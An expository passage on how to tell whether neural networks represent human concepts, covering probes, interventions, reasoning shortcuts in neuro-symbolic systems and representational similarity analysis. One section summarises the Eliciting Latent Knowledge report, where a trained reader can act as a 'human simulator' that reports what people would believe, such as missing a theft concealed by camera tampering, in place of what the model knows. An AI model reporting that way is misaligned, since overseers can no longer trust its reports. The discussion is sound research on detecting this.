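In Network B from the invented animal example, the sum of the two units, *u* + *v*, separates birds from fish. Another weighted sum, (*u* − *v* + 3)/2, is 1 for the large animals and 0 for the small ones. Suppose the next layer reads only *u* + *v*. A probe would recover size perfectly, but size would affect nothing the network does afterward. For example, adding 1 to *u* and subtracting 1 from *v* changes the sparrow's state (1, 4) into the eagle's (2, 3), but the next layer receives 5 in both cases.

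### The pragmatic criterion

Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept cover this case. The representation must be active for the concept's instances, and manipulating it must change its role in the prediction. In network B, size fails the second condition, but *bird* meets it because subtracting 1 from both units turns the sparrow's state into the trout's, and the next layer then receives 3 instead of 5.

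This criterion is pragmatic in that it makes no claim about minds. Freiesleben compares it to the way the variable *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, because raising *m* raises the predicted pull. The criterion still rules out many popular labels, because single units that researchers have credited with a concept often respond only weakly to that concept and don't play its role in the prediction.

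Deleting part of a network can spoil its answers simply by damaging it, so a more informative test is to push a state towards a particular value and predict the new answer. Interchange interventions do this with values taken from other inputs. In an experiment that Williams describes, Chen and colleagues shifted the states of two language models along directions that a probe had linked to latitude and longitude. The models then had to name the country of a city. Shifts away from the city's true coordinates made their answers clearly worse, and shifts towards them made the answers slightly better.

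### Correspondences that a system exploits

Williams asks for more than a structural correspondence before crediting a language model with representing places. A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves a pattern of relations, so that neighboring places might evoke neighboring states, for instance. But such correspondences are easy to find. Distances between states in a frog's brain could happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids.

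A correspondence therefore counts only if the system exploits it, which involves two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity.** The relations between the internal states must affect later processing. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that, when added to a state that would have led a model to output "Poland", led it to output "Warsaw". The same vector turned "China" into "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is only part of the mechanism.
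- **Success relevance.** The system's success at its task must depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one.

The second condition is hard to establish for a model that has only processed text. Its states for color words may mirror the colors, but people's use of color words mirrors the colors too, and the model may be relying only on that pattern of use. Williams proposes separating these explanations by finding cases where word use and the facts differ. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney". An experimenter could shift a model's states towards the true country-capital pairs, or towards the pairs most common in text, and see which shift improves performance more.

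A model's training determines what counts as better performance. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it gives a probable continuation, even a false one. Further training on human ratings of helpfulness and honesty can make correct answers part of the task. The experiment on city locations does not meet this standard, because Chen and colleagues scored two purely predictive models against the map and did not test the rival explanation.

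An internal state could pass the pragmatic criterion for *capital of* on France, Poland and China and still stand for *city most often mentioned with*. The stricter view gives researchers a reason to look for cases where the two differ, such as Australia, where the capital is Canberra but Sydney is mentioned more often.

### World factors, machine variables and human concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give a formal account of when a human name fits a machine variable. It separates three things that the word "concept" tends to run together:

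- **World factors (G)** are the causes of what both observers see, such as the biological processes that ripen an apple.
- **Machine variables (M)** are what the system computes from the image of the apple.
- **Human concepts (H)** are what a particular person extracts from the same image and has names for, such as redness.

Human concepts need not match the factors in the world. A color-blind observer misses real differences, and a doctor has concepts that a patient lacks.

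In the simplest case, where each world factor can change independently and people understand the relevant ones, the machine variables are aligned with the factors if

*M*ⱼ = μⱼ(*G*π(ⱼ), *N*ⱼ)

Here π picks out one factor for each machine variable, μⱼ is a function, and *N*ⱼ is random noise. Each machine variable must depend on only one factor, and some variable must depend on each relevant factor. As a factor increases, any variable that depends on it must, on average, either always increase or always decrease. The same definition applies with the person's concepts in place of the world factors.

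The motivation is a way to give human names to a machine's variables. In a thought experiment, a person has one knob for each concept and a display of those variables. If turning the "size" knob moves a single variable in a consistent direction, the person can call that variable "size" and predict how it will change next.

Suppose size runs from 1 to 4. A variable with the values 10, 20, 30, 40 is aligned, and so is one with the values 4, 3, 2, 1. A variable with the values 3, 1, 4, 2 is not aligned, even though it depends only on size and a lookup table could recover size from it perfectly. A variable equal to size plus brightness is not aligned either, because a person could not tell which of the two had changed it.

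Alignment can also reduce the number of labeled examples needed to name the machine's variables. For 20 yes-or-no concepts, Marconato, Passerini and Teso's estimates imply about 20 examples if the variables are aligned, since one intervention per concept is enough. If the variables scramble the concepts, the estimates imply up to 2²⁰ examples, about a million.

Accurate labels do not guarantee alignment. In one example, a network learns to encode a figure's shape and size from labeled pictures in which the figure is always centered. When the figure appears elsewhere in later pictures, a classifier can partly predict its position from the shape and size variables, so those variables carry information that their names don't cover.

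The definition relates states to states and doesn't include the steps that compute *M*, so two systems can both satisfy it even if they compute *M* in quite different ways. Marconato, Passerini and Teso also treat perfect alignment as unnecessary for communication, since people talk without fully agreeing on what their words mean.

### Two digits that can trade places

Neuro-symbolic systems use symbols named in advance. A neural network turns an input into these symbols, and fixed rules derive the answer from them. The training data usually include only the correct answers, because labeling the symbols is expensive.

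Suppose the input is two pictures, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, and the answer is whether the digits are equal. The same network reads each picture separately, and a fixed rule compares the results. The training data does not rule out a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Pictures | Intended reading | Swapped reading | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | Yes |
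| 0 and 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | No |
| 1 and 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | No |
| 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Yes |

The table covers every possible case, so more data of this kind can't help. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained such a system 20 times. All 20 runs solved the task, but 11 had swapped the digits, which is about the half expected by chance.

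The swapped system still satisfies the definition of alignment, because its variable, 1 − *G*, depends on one factor and always decreases as that factor increases. A person who could adjust the variable with a knob would notice the reversal at once and exchange the two names. The mistake is in the names the designers chose beforehand, and a single labeled picture would correct it.

### When the wrong name does harm

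*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls it a reasoning shortcut when a system gives correct answers that obey the rules but its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. One of its examples is a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. If the network confuses the two, the car still stops whenever it should.

Reusing the symbols in another system can be dangerous. An ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency, so its designers might combine the same network with a rule that permits this. If the network's "red light" symbol also responds to pedestrians, the ambulance would then drive on when there are people in the road. Even in the ordinary car, the explanation "red light" would be false whenever the car had stopped for a person.

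Renaming a network's symbols after training corrects only some errors. If the network has swapped *pedestrian* and *red light*, swapping their labels corrects the error. If its "red light" symbol is active for both and no other symbol separates them, relabeling cannot recover the distinction. The second error also violates the definition of alignment, because one variable depends on two factors.

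### Which remedies work

Some shortcuts stop working when the task changes. Suppose a system must determine whether the number of 1s is odd, but it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. With three digits, it counts 3 − *n* ones instead of *n*, which changes odd to even and even to odd, so every answer is wrong. With four digits, every answer is still right, because *n* and 4 − *n* are both odd or both even. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), systems trained on the four-digit task identified the digits with 50% accuracy, so training did not favor the intended reading.

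The three-digit task removes the swap only if the network reads each digit separately. If it reads all three together, it can map each of the four odd combinations to any odd combination, and each of the four even ones to any even one. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) counts 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 such mappings, one of which is the intended one.

Adding a second task can help, but its effect is easy to misjudge. Suppose a system learns from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still come out right. Also training on the products, 20 and 6, rules out that reading, but the system could still exchange 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, because swapping two numbers changes neither their sum nor their product. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues are therefore not quite correct when they write that only the intended reading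 remains. A third task, saying which digit is larger, would rule out these swaps.

Their overview compares many remedies, including these:

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts directly | Penalizes wrong readings | Expensive, and may require every combination of concepts |
| Give a few labeled examples of each concept | Needs far fewer labels | Instances of a concept must form clear clusters |
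| Train on several tasks | Excludes readings that fit only one | The tasks must complement each other |
| Process each object separately | Stops the network mixing up objects | Doesn't prevent the swap of 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruct the input from the symbols | Discourages merging concepts | One-to-one swaps survive, and street scenes are hard to reconstruct |
| Encourage varied use of the symbols | Cheap | No guarantee that the meanings are right |

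*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that one labeled example per concept raised a standard system's F1 score for concepts, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on a logic task. Real driving images are harder. The overview lists four remedies that researchers have tried on them, including direct labels, and none prevented every shortcut.

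Designers would like to know in advance whether a task has shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and proves that deciding whether a task is free of them is coNP-complete. This means a shortcut is easy to verify once found, but no known method can quickly confirm its absence in every case. Checking only pairwise swaps can miss shortcuts in which three or more symbols trade places in a cycle.

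Where shortcuts remain, a system could at least indicate which names are doubtful. For pictures of a 0 and a 1, it should give equal probability to the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0). Van Krieken and colleagues point out that systems that assign probabilities to the two digits independently can't do this. Giving each digit a probability of 0.5 assigns 0.25 to each of the four readings, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which loses the information about whether the digits are equal. When a network scored the four pairs jointly, it learned to divide its probability between the two valid readings and still solved the task.

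These theorems don't apply directly to language models, which usually have no named slots or fixed rules. The underlying problem remains, because more than one label can fit the same evidence about a representation, just as plus and quus both fit the same past sums.

### The tree and the plastic tree

It seems clear what a machine's variable for 0 should match, but this is less clear for most concepts. A person who sorts trees from other objects looks for a trunk, branches and leaves, so a good plastic tree passes as a tree. A machine that also calls it a tree has matched the concept perfectly if the target is the person's sorting procedure. But if the target is what the person is trying to identify, the machine has made the same mistake as the person.

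The framework of Marconato, Passerini and Teso can describe alignment with either human concepts or the factors in the world. They define human concepts as what a person extracts from an observation, so a convincing plastic tree counts as *tree*. Alignment with the world factors would require the machine to separate living wood from plastic. They choose the person's own vocabulary because their aim is communication. That seems reasonable for explaining a decision to someone, but it would be the wrong choice for estimating how much carbon a forest stores.

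On reflection, most people would judge by the world factors. Someone who learns that the tree is plastic says they were wrong to call it a tree, not that it has stopped being one. This fits Shea's distinction between what a concept refers to and the information a thinker uses to apply it. But people may not be tracking anything precise. A banana plant looks like a tree but has no woody trunk, and many people who use the word "tree" have never decided whether it applies, so there is no boundary for a machine to match in that case.

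### Reporting what a model knows

The difference between the two targets becomes a practical problem when people train a reader, such as a probe, to answer questions from a model's internal state. Suppose a model predicts what a forest camera will show over the coming year. Since plastic trees don't drop their leaves, the model's internal states come to differ for plastic and real trees, even when a person looking at today's picture would mistake one for the other. Researchers then train a reader on people's answers to the question "Is this a tree?"

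| Scene | Person's label | Reader that reports what the model knows | Reader that predicts the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Tree | Tree | Tree |
| Lamppost | Not a tree | Not a tree | Not a tree |
| Convincing plastic oak | Tree | Not a tree | Tree |

The two readers give the same answers for the oak and the lamppost, but training rewards the second reader on the plastic oak because it reproduces the person's mistake.

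Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. They call the first kind of reader a direct translator and the second a human simulator. Their example is a vault where thieves have tampered with the camera, so that a diamond still seems to be in place after it is stolen. The report considers various ways to favor the translator, such as penalizing complicated or slow readers, and for each describes a conceivable model on which the simulator would still be favored.

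One partial remedy is to put plastic trees in front of the camera and label them correctly. This rules out a reader that predicts what a casual observer would say, but not one that predicts what a careful inspector would say. That reader will fail on any fake the inspector would miss. The remedy therefore works only as far as people can check the facts, which limits its value because a reader would be most useful for facts that people can't check.

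### Whether a translation exists

A direct translator can only work if the model has internal states that correspond to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which a model's internal picture of the world is so unlike ours that no simple part of it corresponds to *diamond* or *tree*. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is more optimistic. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, only a small amount of the information about most things is relevant far away from them, so very different minds will tend to settle on the same summaries of that information. If *tree* is such a summary, a capable model should have an internal state that represents it.

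Freiesleben describes a similar disagreement about existing networks. Olah and colleagues hold that certain tasks require a universal set of concepts. Boge replies that networks develop only proxies, which play a concept's inferential role in some contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. Image networks also rely on predictive textures that people don't use. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

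But a model with many alien concepts might still allow a translation of ours. If real and plastic trees lead the forest model to different predictions, then some function of its states, possibly a complicated one, separates them. Finding that function is difficult, especially when a human simulator may be simpler. If the difference never affects the model's predictions, training does nothing to preserve it, and the model's states may not encode it. So whether *tree* is translatable depends partly on what the model has had to predict, and the answer could differ between concepts.

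### Teaching a model new words

Translating a model's concepts into human language may require words that don't exist yet. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues for inventing them. Its method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that stands for that word, using examples of the intended behavior. All the other weights stay fixed, so the word has to draw on what the model can already do. One such word let the researchers control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

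In a follow-up, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain the new words in ordinary language. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in a prompt and checking whether it produced the same behavior. This applies the pragmatic criterion to a definition, and it is a better test than judging whether the explanation sounds right. Some explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that look unrelated to a human reader but affect the model in a similar way.

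The early examples included length, flattery and incorrect answers, for which people already have words. They show that a new word can refer to something inside a model, but they do not yet show that people can learn a concept they lacked from such a word. Showing this would require a person to apply the word correctly to new cases without the model's help.

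## Shared similarity structure as a test of shared concepts

Another approach compares whole sets of concepts, rather than probing for one at a time, and doesn't name any dimension of either system. It proposes that two systems share concepts if they place the same items close together and the same items far apart. A person and a network would share the concept *dog* if both put dogs close to wolves, further from sparrows and further still from trucks, and if their relative distances also matched for everything else. The comparison uses only the final representations, so if the proposal is right, the two systems don't have to produce them in the same way.

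### Churchland's state spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in a 1989 book that closeness between activations in a neural network captures similarity of meaning. In a layer with three units, each activation is a point in a three-dimensional "state space", and things with similar meanings should produce nearby points. One of his examples is a space for faces, with dimensions such as nose width. He thought a realistic version would need at least twenty dimensions.

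In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) list findings that this view explains. People tend to agree about which things are similar, they recognize a word faster after a related word, and they treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

But the view needs a way to compare two individuals' spaces. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that your space and mine can be the same only if their dimensions mean the same, and deciding whether they do is the problem we started with.

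Laakso and Cottrell answer that nobody needs to interpret the dimensions. They measure the distance between every pair of points in one network, do the same in the other, and correlate the two lists. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space leaves the result unchanged, and the networks can have different numbers of units. In the invented animal example, every distance in network B is √2 times the corresponding distance in network A, so the correlation is exactly 1.

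### Networks that receive colors in different codes

Laakso and Cottrell tried their measure on small networks that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each group of networks received the samples in a different code, so they compare the networks to species with different sense organs.

| Code | What the network received for each sample |
|---|---|
| Real | Light readings at 12 wavelengths, as numbers between 0 and 1 |
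| Binary | The same readings as 96 binary digits |
| Gaussian | Each reading spread over five units tuned to different intensities |
| Sequential | The three digits of the sample's position in the list |

The sequential code contains no measurement of light. It works only because the list was sorted by color, with 115 reds first and then 120 yellows, so a sample's number gives some information about its color.

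In the first experiment, each network had three hidden units between input and output. Correlations between networks that used the same code but started from different random weights were always above 0.87. Correlations between networks with the real, binary and Gaussian codes were above 0.8, and correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

The 0.8 figure is less impressive than it looks, because these three codes were already similar before training. The real and Gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated at about 0.6 with each. The sequential networks are better evidence, because their inputs were almost uncorrelated with those of the other three.

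In a second experiment, the number of hidden units ranged from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. The rest agreed closely with others that used the same code (0.93 on average), although their hidden states correlated only weakly with their inputs (about 0.2 to 0.3). So the networks had not simply copied the arrangement of the inputs.

But the correlation between networks given light readings and networks given list positions was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell suggest that shorter training is the likely reason. Even so, two networks that had learned from the same five labels arranged the samples quite differently. In a longer paper in 2000, they compared the rank order of the distances and reported high agreement among all networks with at least three hidden units.

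### The same arrangement with different meanings

Fodor and Lepore (1999) were not persuaded. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, they distinguish a neural space, whose dimensions are neurons, from a semantic space, whose dimensions are properties such as hardness or weight. Laakso and Cottrell compare neural spaces. Even if two brains arrange their states in the same way, we need a further argument to show that the states mean the same thing, and Fodor and Lepore say that Churchland doesn't provide one.

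One network might represent four musical notes by pitch, and another might represent four cups of water by temperature. If both place their items at equal intervals along a line, the distances between items match perfectly, but the networks don't share any concepts.

The obvious reply is that Laakso and Cottrell label each point with the stimulus that produced it. They compare the distance between two samples in one network with the distance between the same two samples in the other, so they would never match a note with a cup of water. Churchland likewise came to hold that meaning depends partly on causal links to the world. Fodor and Lepore think this concedes too much. If a causal link to red things is enough to give a dimension its meaning, a causal link to dogs should be enough to give *dog* its meaning, and the position of *dog* in the space would add nothing to that meaning.

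This seems to be a strong objection to distances as an account of what a concept refers to. It is weaker against the more modest claim that distances measure something about the information a thinker attaches to a concept, which Shea distinguishes from the concept's reference. Two people can both refer to dogs while one thinks of dogs as more like wolves and the other as more like cats. So two systems may share a concept even if their distances differ. If the distances match, that shows the systems organize the same items in similar ways.

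Labels also leave some ambiguity about which concept a system represents. If all the photographs show real trees, a system that represents trees and one that represents tree-shaped things can place the photographs at identical distances from one another.

Even without labels, a large and irregular set of items leaves fewer possible ways to match the items in two systems. The four animals in network A form a square, and a square looks the same after eight rotations and reflections, so the distances alone don't determine which corner is the sparrow. If all six distances were different, only one assignment would fit. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues describes a 2002 method by Goldstone and Rogosky that uses such irregularities to work out which concepts in two systems correspond, without matching any in advance.

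Fodor and Lepore's other main worry is that no two people believe exactly the same things. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space then has a dimension that mine lacks, and it isn't clear how similar our concepts of Nebraska are. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003), by the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón, discusses this as the "collateral information problem". It arises because people can have very different histories.

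A researcher can avoid the practical difficulty by leaving out Guadalajara and comparing only the places we both know, but then the answer depends on the choice of items. In another of Fodor and Lepore's examples, you and I agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but you also believe that they are more animate than turtles. We might match perfectly on a test of rocks alone, but our distances could differ if the test also included turtles.

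They also doubt that similarity is enough to show that two concepts are the same. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it can be very similar to one without a tiger, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone there. Likewise, a network could reproduce nearly all human similarity judgments and still miss the one distinction that a decision depends on.

### Representational similarity analysis, step by step

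Neuroscientists had a version of the same problem, since the units of a model don't correspond one-to-one to the electrodes or scanner readings that measure a brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, introduced the method that is now standard for such comparisons, usually abbreviated to RSA. The idea of comparing relations between items, as opposed to the items' states, is older and goes back at least to work by Shepard and Chipman in 1970. RSA has three steps:

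1. Present the same items to both systems and record a list of numbers, the response vector, for each item.
2. Within each system, compute how different the response vectors are for every pair of items. The resulting table is the representational dissimilarity matrix. For *n* items it has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate entries.
3. Rank the entries of each table from smallest to largest and correlate the two sets of ranks. The result, Spearman's ρ, is 1 if the orders agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

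Researchers can skip the first step for people and fill in the human table from similarity judgments. They can also build both tables from brain measurements. One study compared electrode recordings from monkeys with brain scans of people who had seen the same images.

In an example with invented numbers, people rate how different four animals are on a scale from 0 to 10. A model with two units responds to the sparrow with (0, 0), the trout with (3, 0), the eagle with (0, 4) and the shark with (3, 6). Its first unit separates fish from birds, and its second tracks size. For instance, the distance between the model's responses to the eagle and the shark is √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6.

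| Pair | People's rating | Rank | Model's distance | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, eagle | 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 3 | 4 |
| Trout, shark | 3 | 2 | 6.0 | 5 | 9 |
| Eagle, shark | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Sparrow, trout | 7 | 4 | 3.0 | 1 | 9 |
| Eagle, trout | 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sparrow, shark | 9 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 | 0 |

When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6*S*/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the last column and *m* is the number of pairs. Here *S* = 24 and *m* = 6, so ρ = 1 − 144/210 ≈ 0.31. The match is poor because people group the animals mainly by kind, while the model puts more weight on size.

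Dividing the second unit's values by 4 moves the eagle to (0, 1) and the shark to (3, 1.5). The sparrow and the eagle become the closest pair, the trout and the shark come next, and only the two middle pairs are in the wrong order. *S* falls to 2 and ρ rises to 0.94. The model has gained no information, since multiplying by 4 would restore the old values. A low RSA score can therefore mean that a model lacks a distinction people make, or only that it gives that distinction too little weight.

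### Picking the odd one out

Much of the data on human similarity judgments comes from asking people to pick the odd one out of three pictures. The answer is clear for some sets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of image networks with 1.46 million human choices of the odd one out among three pictures. For each network, the two pictures that produced the most similar internal states were treated as a pair, and the third was counted as the network's choice. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. Because people often disagree with one another, even an ideal predictor would match them only about 67% of the time.

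The researchers fitted a linear map to each network's states and tested it on objects they had not used for fitting. With these maps, the best networks reached 60% to 61.5%. A model built directly from human choices, which can't process new pictures, reached about 64%. The maps also improved the networks' match with two other sets of judgments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen.

Neither larger networks nor more advanced architectures matched people better. A network's accuracy at classifying photographs correlated only 0.10 with its agreement with people. The training data and objective mattered much more. But the best networks scored about the same despite training on anywhere from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more data would close the gap.

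### Training on eight categories

A result from May 2026 supports the emphasis on training objectives, though in a surprising direction. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks to sort photographs into very few categories. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that normally has 1,000 categories. They made the new categories as follows:

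1. Run all the photographs through an existing network, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and record its internal states.
2. Find the three directions along which these states vary most.
3. Split the photographs at the median along each direction, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups.
4. Train a new network, starting from random weights, to predict each photograph's group.

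The groups are not everyday categories. CLIP's first direction separates natural objects from manufactured ones, but its second separates big cats from fruit on branches. Each label gives the new network at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for 1,000 equally common categories.

Mehta and Bonner used RSA to compare the networks with a table of similarities derived from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. They chose the best layer of each network on 370 object concepts and measured the match on 1,484 others, which form about 1.1 million pairs. The eight-category network matched the human similarities better than a network with the same design and 1,000 categories, and was closer to them for 82% of individual concepts.

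It also scored higher than every existing image network in the comparison, including CLIP and the 2025 model DINOv3, although Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences for statistical significance. Networks trained with coarse labels on 10,000 photographs scored higher than the 1,000-category network trained on about a million.

Labels made by hand also worked, so the new networks' match with human judgments can't come entirely from human-like categories inherited from CLIP, which had learned from captions written by people. Mehta and Bonner divided the ImageNet categories by whether things are natural or artificial, small or large, and usually indoors or outdoors. A network trained on the resulting eight groups still matched human judgments better than the 1,000-category network, though slightly less well than the one with labels from CLIP. But the choice of groups matters. When the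 researchers derived them from raw pixels, the trained networks matched higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did.

This raises a problem for treating similarity structure as a full test of shared concepts. Nobody had trained the best-matching network to tell a dog from a cat, which people do effortlessly. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that human vision needs finer distinctions than can be learned from a few broad categories.

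The measure may favor broad categories. The full set of 1,854 concepts forms about 1.7 million pairs, but only about 21,000 (1.2%) are pairs among the 205 living things. A network could therefore score well by separating animals from tools and food, even if it represented the similarities among animals poorly. The 82% figure has the same limitation, since it is based on comparing each concept with all the others, most of which belong to different categories.

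Part of the advantage may also come from weighting, as in the sparrow and shark example. When Mehta and Bonner fitted linear maps to predict brain responses, the coarsely trained networks only matched the 1,000-category network, and they needed 32 categories to do so. This suggests that coarse training mainly makes broad distinctions larger and adds little information that the 1,000-category network lacked.

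### What distances leave out

RSA is designed to ignore single units. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes the dissimilarity table as a summary that abstracts from the roles of individual neurons. This abstraction makes it possible to compare a brain with a network, but it also means that networks A and B get a perfect score even though only one of them has a unit for *bird*.

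The table also leaves out how later stages use the states. Suppose another network is like A, except that its first unit is 1 for fish and 0 for birds. All the distances are the same as in A, but if A's later stages received this network's states, they would treat every sparrow as a trout. The sufficiency argument required two systems to use their matching states in corresponding ways, and the table provides no evidence about whether they do.

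Shared similarity structure provides at least some evidence of a linear match between two systems. If all the straight-line distances in the two systems are equal, then some combination of shifting, rotating and reflecting turns one set of states into the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares only the order of the distances, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that such a transformation exists.

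The calculation also leaves out how a system reaches a state. A color network that receives light readings and one that receives positions in a list could end up with the same table, and researchers couldn't tell from the table which network produced it. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers can therefore be wrong when they infer mechanism from RSA.

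## Similar geometry with different computation

A high RSA score means that two systems place the same items at similar relative distances, but it does not by itself justify inferring that they reach their states in similar ways. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this inference on systems they had deliberately made different.

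The simplest pair of systems receives objects described by two numbers. In the first system, the similarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between their points. In the second, it depends on the angle between those points, measured at the origin (0, 0).

| Categories | Centers of the two groups | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and bicycles | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 76° |
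| Dogs and airplanes | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 0° |

Both systems separate birds from bicycles, so their geometries correlate strongly. Dogs and airplanes are just as far apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so only the first system separates them clearly and the geometries correlate only weakly. A researcher who tested only birds and bicycles would see no sign that the systems work differently.

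### Networks that read a single pixel

Something similar can happen with real photographs. Dujmović and colleagues produced it as follows:

1. Train an image network on photographs in ten categories, and measure the distances between the categories in one of its later layers.
2. Choose ten pixel positions, one per category, so that the distances between the positions follow the distances between the categories (with a rank correlation above 0.9).
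3. Alter one pixel in every photograph, at the position assigned to its category.
4. Train a second network on the altered photographs.

The second network learned to rely on the pixel. It classified altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on the originals. Yet on altered photographs, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as that between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances or reversed them.

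The researchers then replaced the first network with recordings from two macaques, taken in a brain area that helps recognize objects. This time they marked each of 3,200 pictures with a 5 × 5 pixel patch. A network that had learned to read only the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary pictures did.

Ordinary photographs don't contain patches positioned to fit a monkey's brain data, but a match doesn't require such deliberate fitting. In a last experiment, with human brain data, the researchers placed the pixels by hand according to a simple hierarchy, with pixels for living things near one another and pixels for faces closer together still. The resulting networks again matched the brain data as well as a normally trained network did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels matched less well. Color and texture probably follow a similar hierarchy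 in real photographs, since a dog looks more like a cat than like a ship. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that such confounds are likely, though they don't identify one behind any published result.

The sufficiency argument requires two systems to match on all inputs. The pixel networks stop matching when the pixel is removed, so they are not counterexamples. They do illustrate the evidential claim, because one could have predicted this failure by knowing that a network was reading a pixel, but not from the score alone.

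Some philosophers hold that a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states in the same system. They could accept that the patch network and the monkey represent the eight categories similarly in the pictures with the patch. But the two match poorly on the pictures without it, so this view faces Fodor and Lepore's problem of deciding which items to compare.

### What the choice of distance assumes

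A system's geometry depends on how we measure distance, even for a fixed set of pictures. Suppose three units respond to one picture with (1, 2, 3) and to another with (2, 4, 6), which is the same pattern at twice the strength. The straight-line distance between these responses is √14, or about 3.7. Another common measure, 1 minus the correlation between the responses, is 0 here because correlation doesn't depend on overall strength.

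Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, shows that the choice between correlation and straight-line distance can change the conclusion of an experiment. Ramírez and colleagues had recorded how a face-selective area of the human brain responds to faces turned to different angles. One hypothesis was that each neuron prefers a single view, and the other was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45° to the left and to the right. The data favored the single-view hypothesis under correlation but did not separate the two hypotheses under straight-line distance.

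Using each measure therefore means assuming which differences later stages use. Grujičić argues that researchers rarely check that assumption, so a good score doesn't show which mechanism a network and a brain share. It also doesn't show what their states are about. Some networks that rely heavily on texture match the geometry of the human visual cortex as well as other networks do, even though people recognize objects mainly by shape.

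The first of these problems has at least a partial remedy. Grujičić suggests checking which measure of geometric similarity best predicts how alike networks are in their performance, for example whether they make the same mistakes on silhouettes and drawings. If two networks have nearly identical geometries under some measure but make quite different mistakes, the measure probably reflects something that recognition doesn't depend on.

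### Networks that learn an easy and a hard feature

The pixel networks matched in geometry but differed in computation, and the opposite also happens. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value at one position, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other positions was odd. The networks learned both features perfectly and also got them right on lists they had not seen in training.

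In the layer just before the output, the two features had the same role, each determining one yes-or-no answer. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer's activations and the hard feature for only about 5%.

A network can use both features equally well despite this gap. Suppose a state has two numbers, the first equal to 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second equal to 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. If all combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance. The next layer can still read both features perfectly from the signs. But distances between states mostly reflect the easy feature, because changing it moves the state by 6, while changing the hard one moves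 it by only 2.

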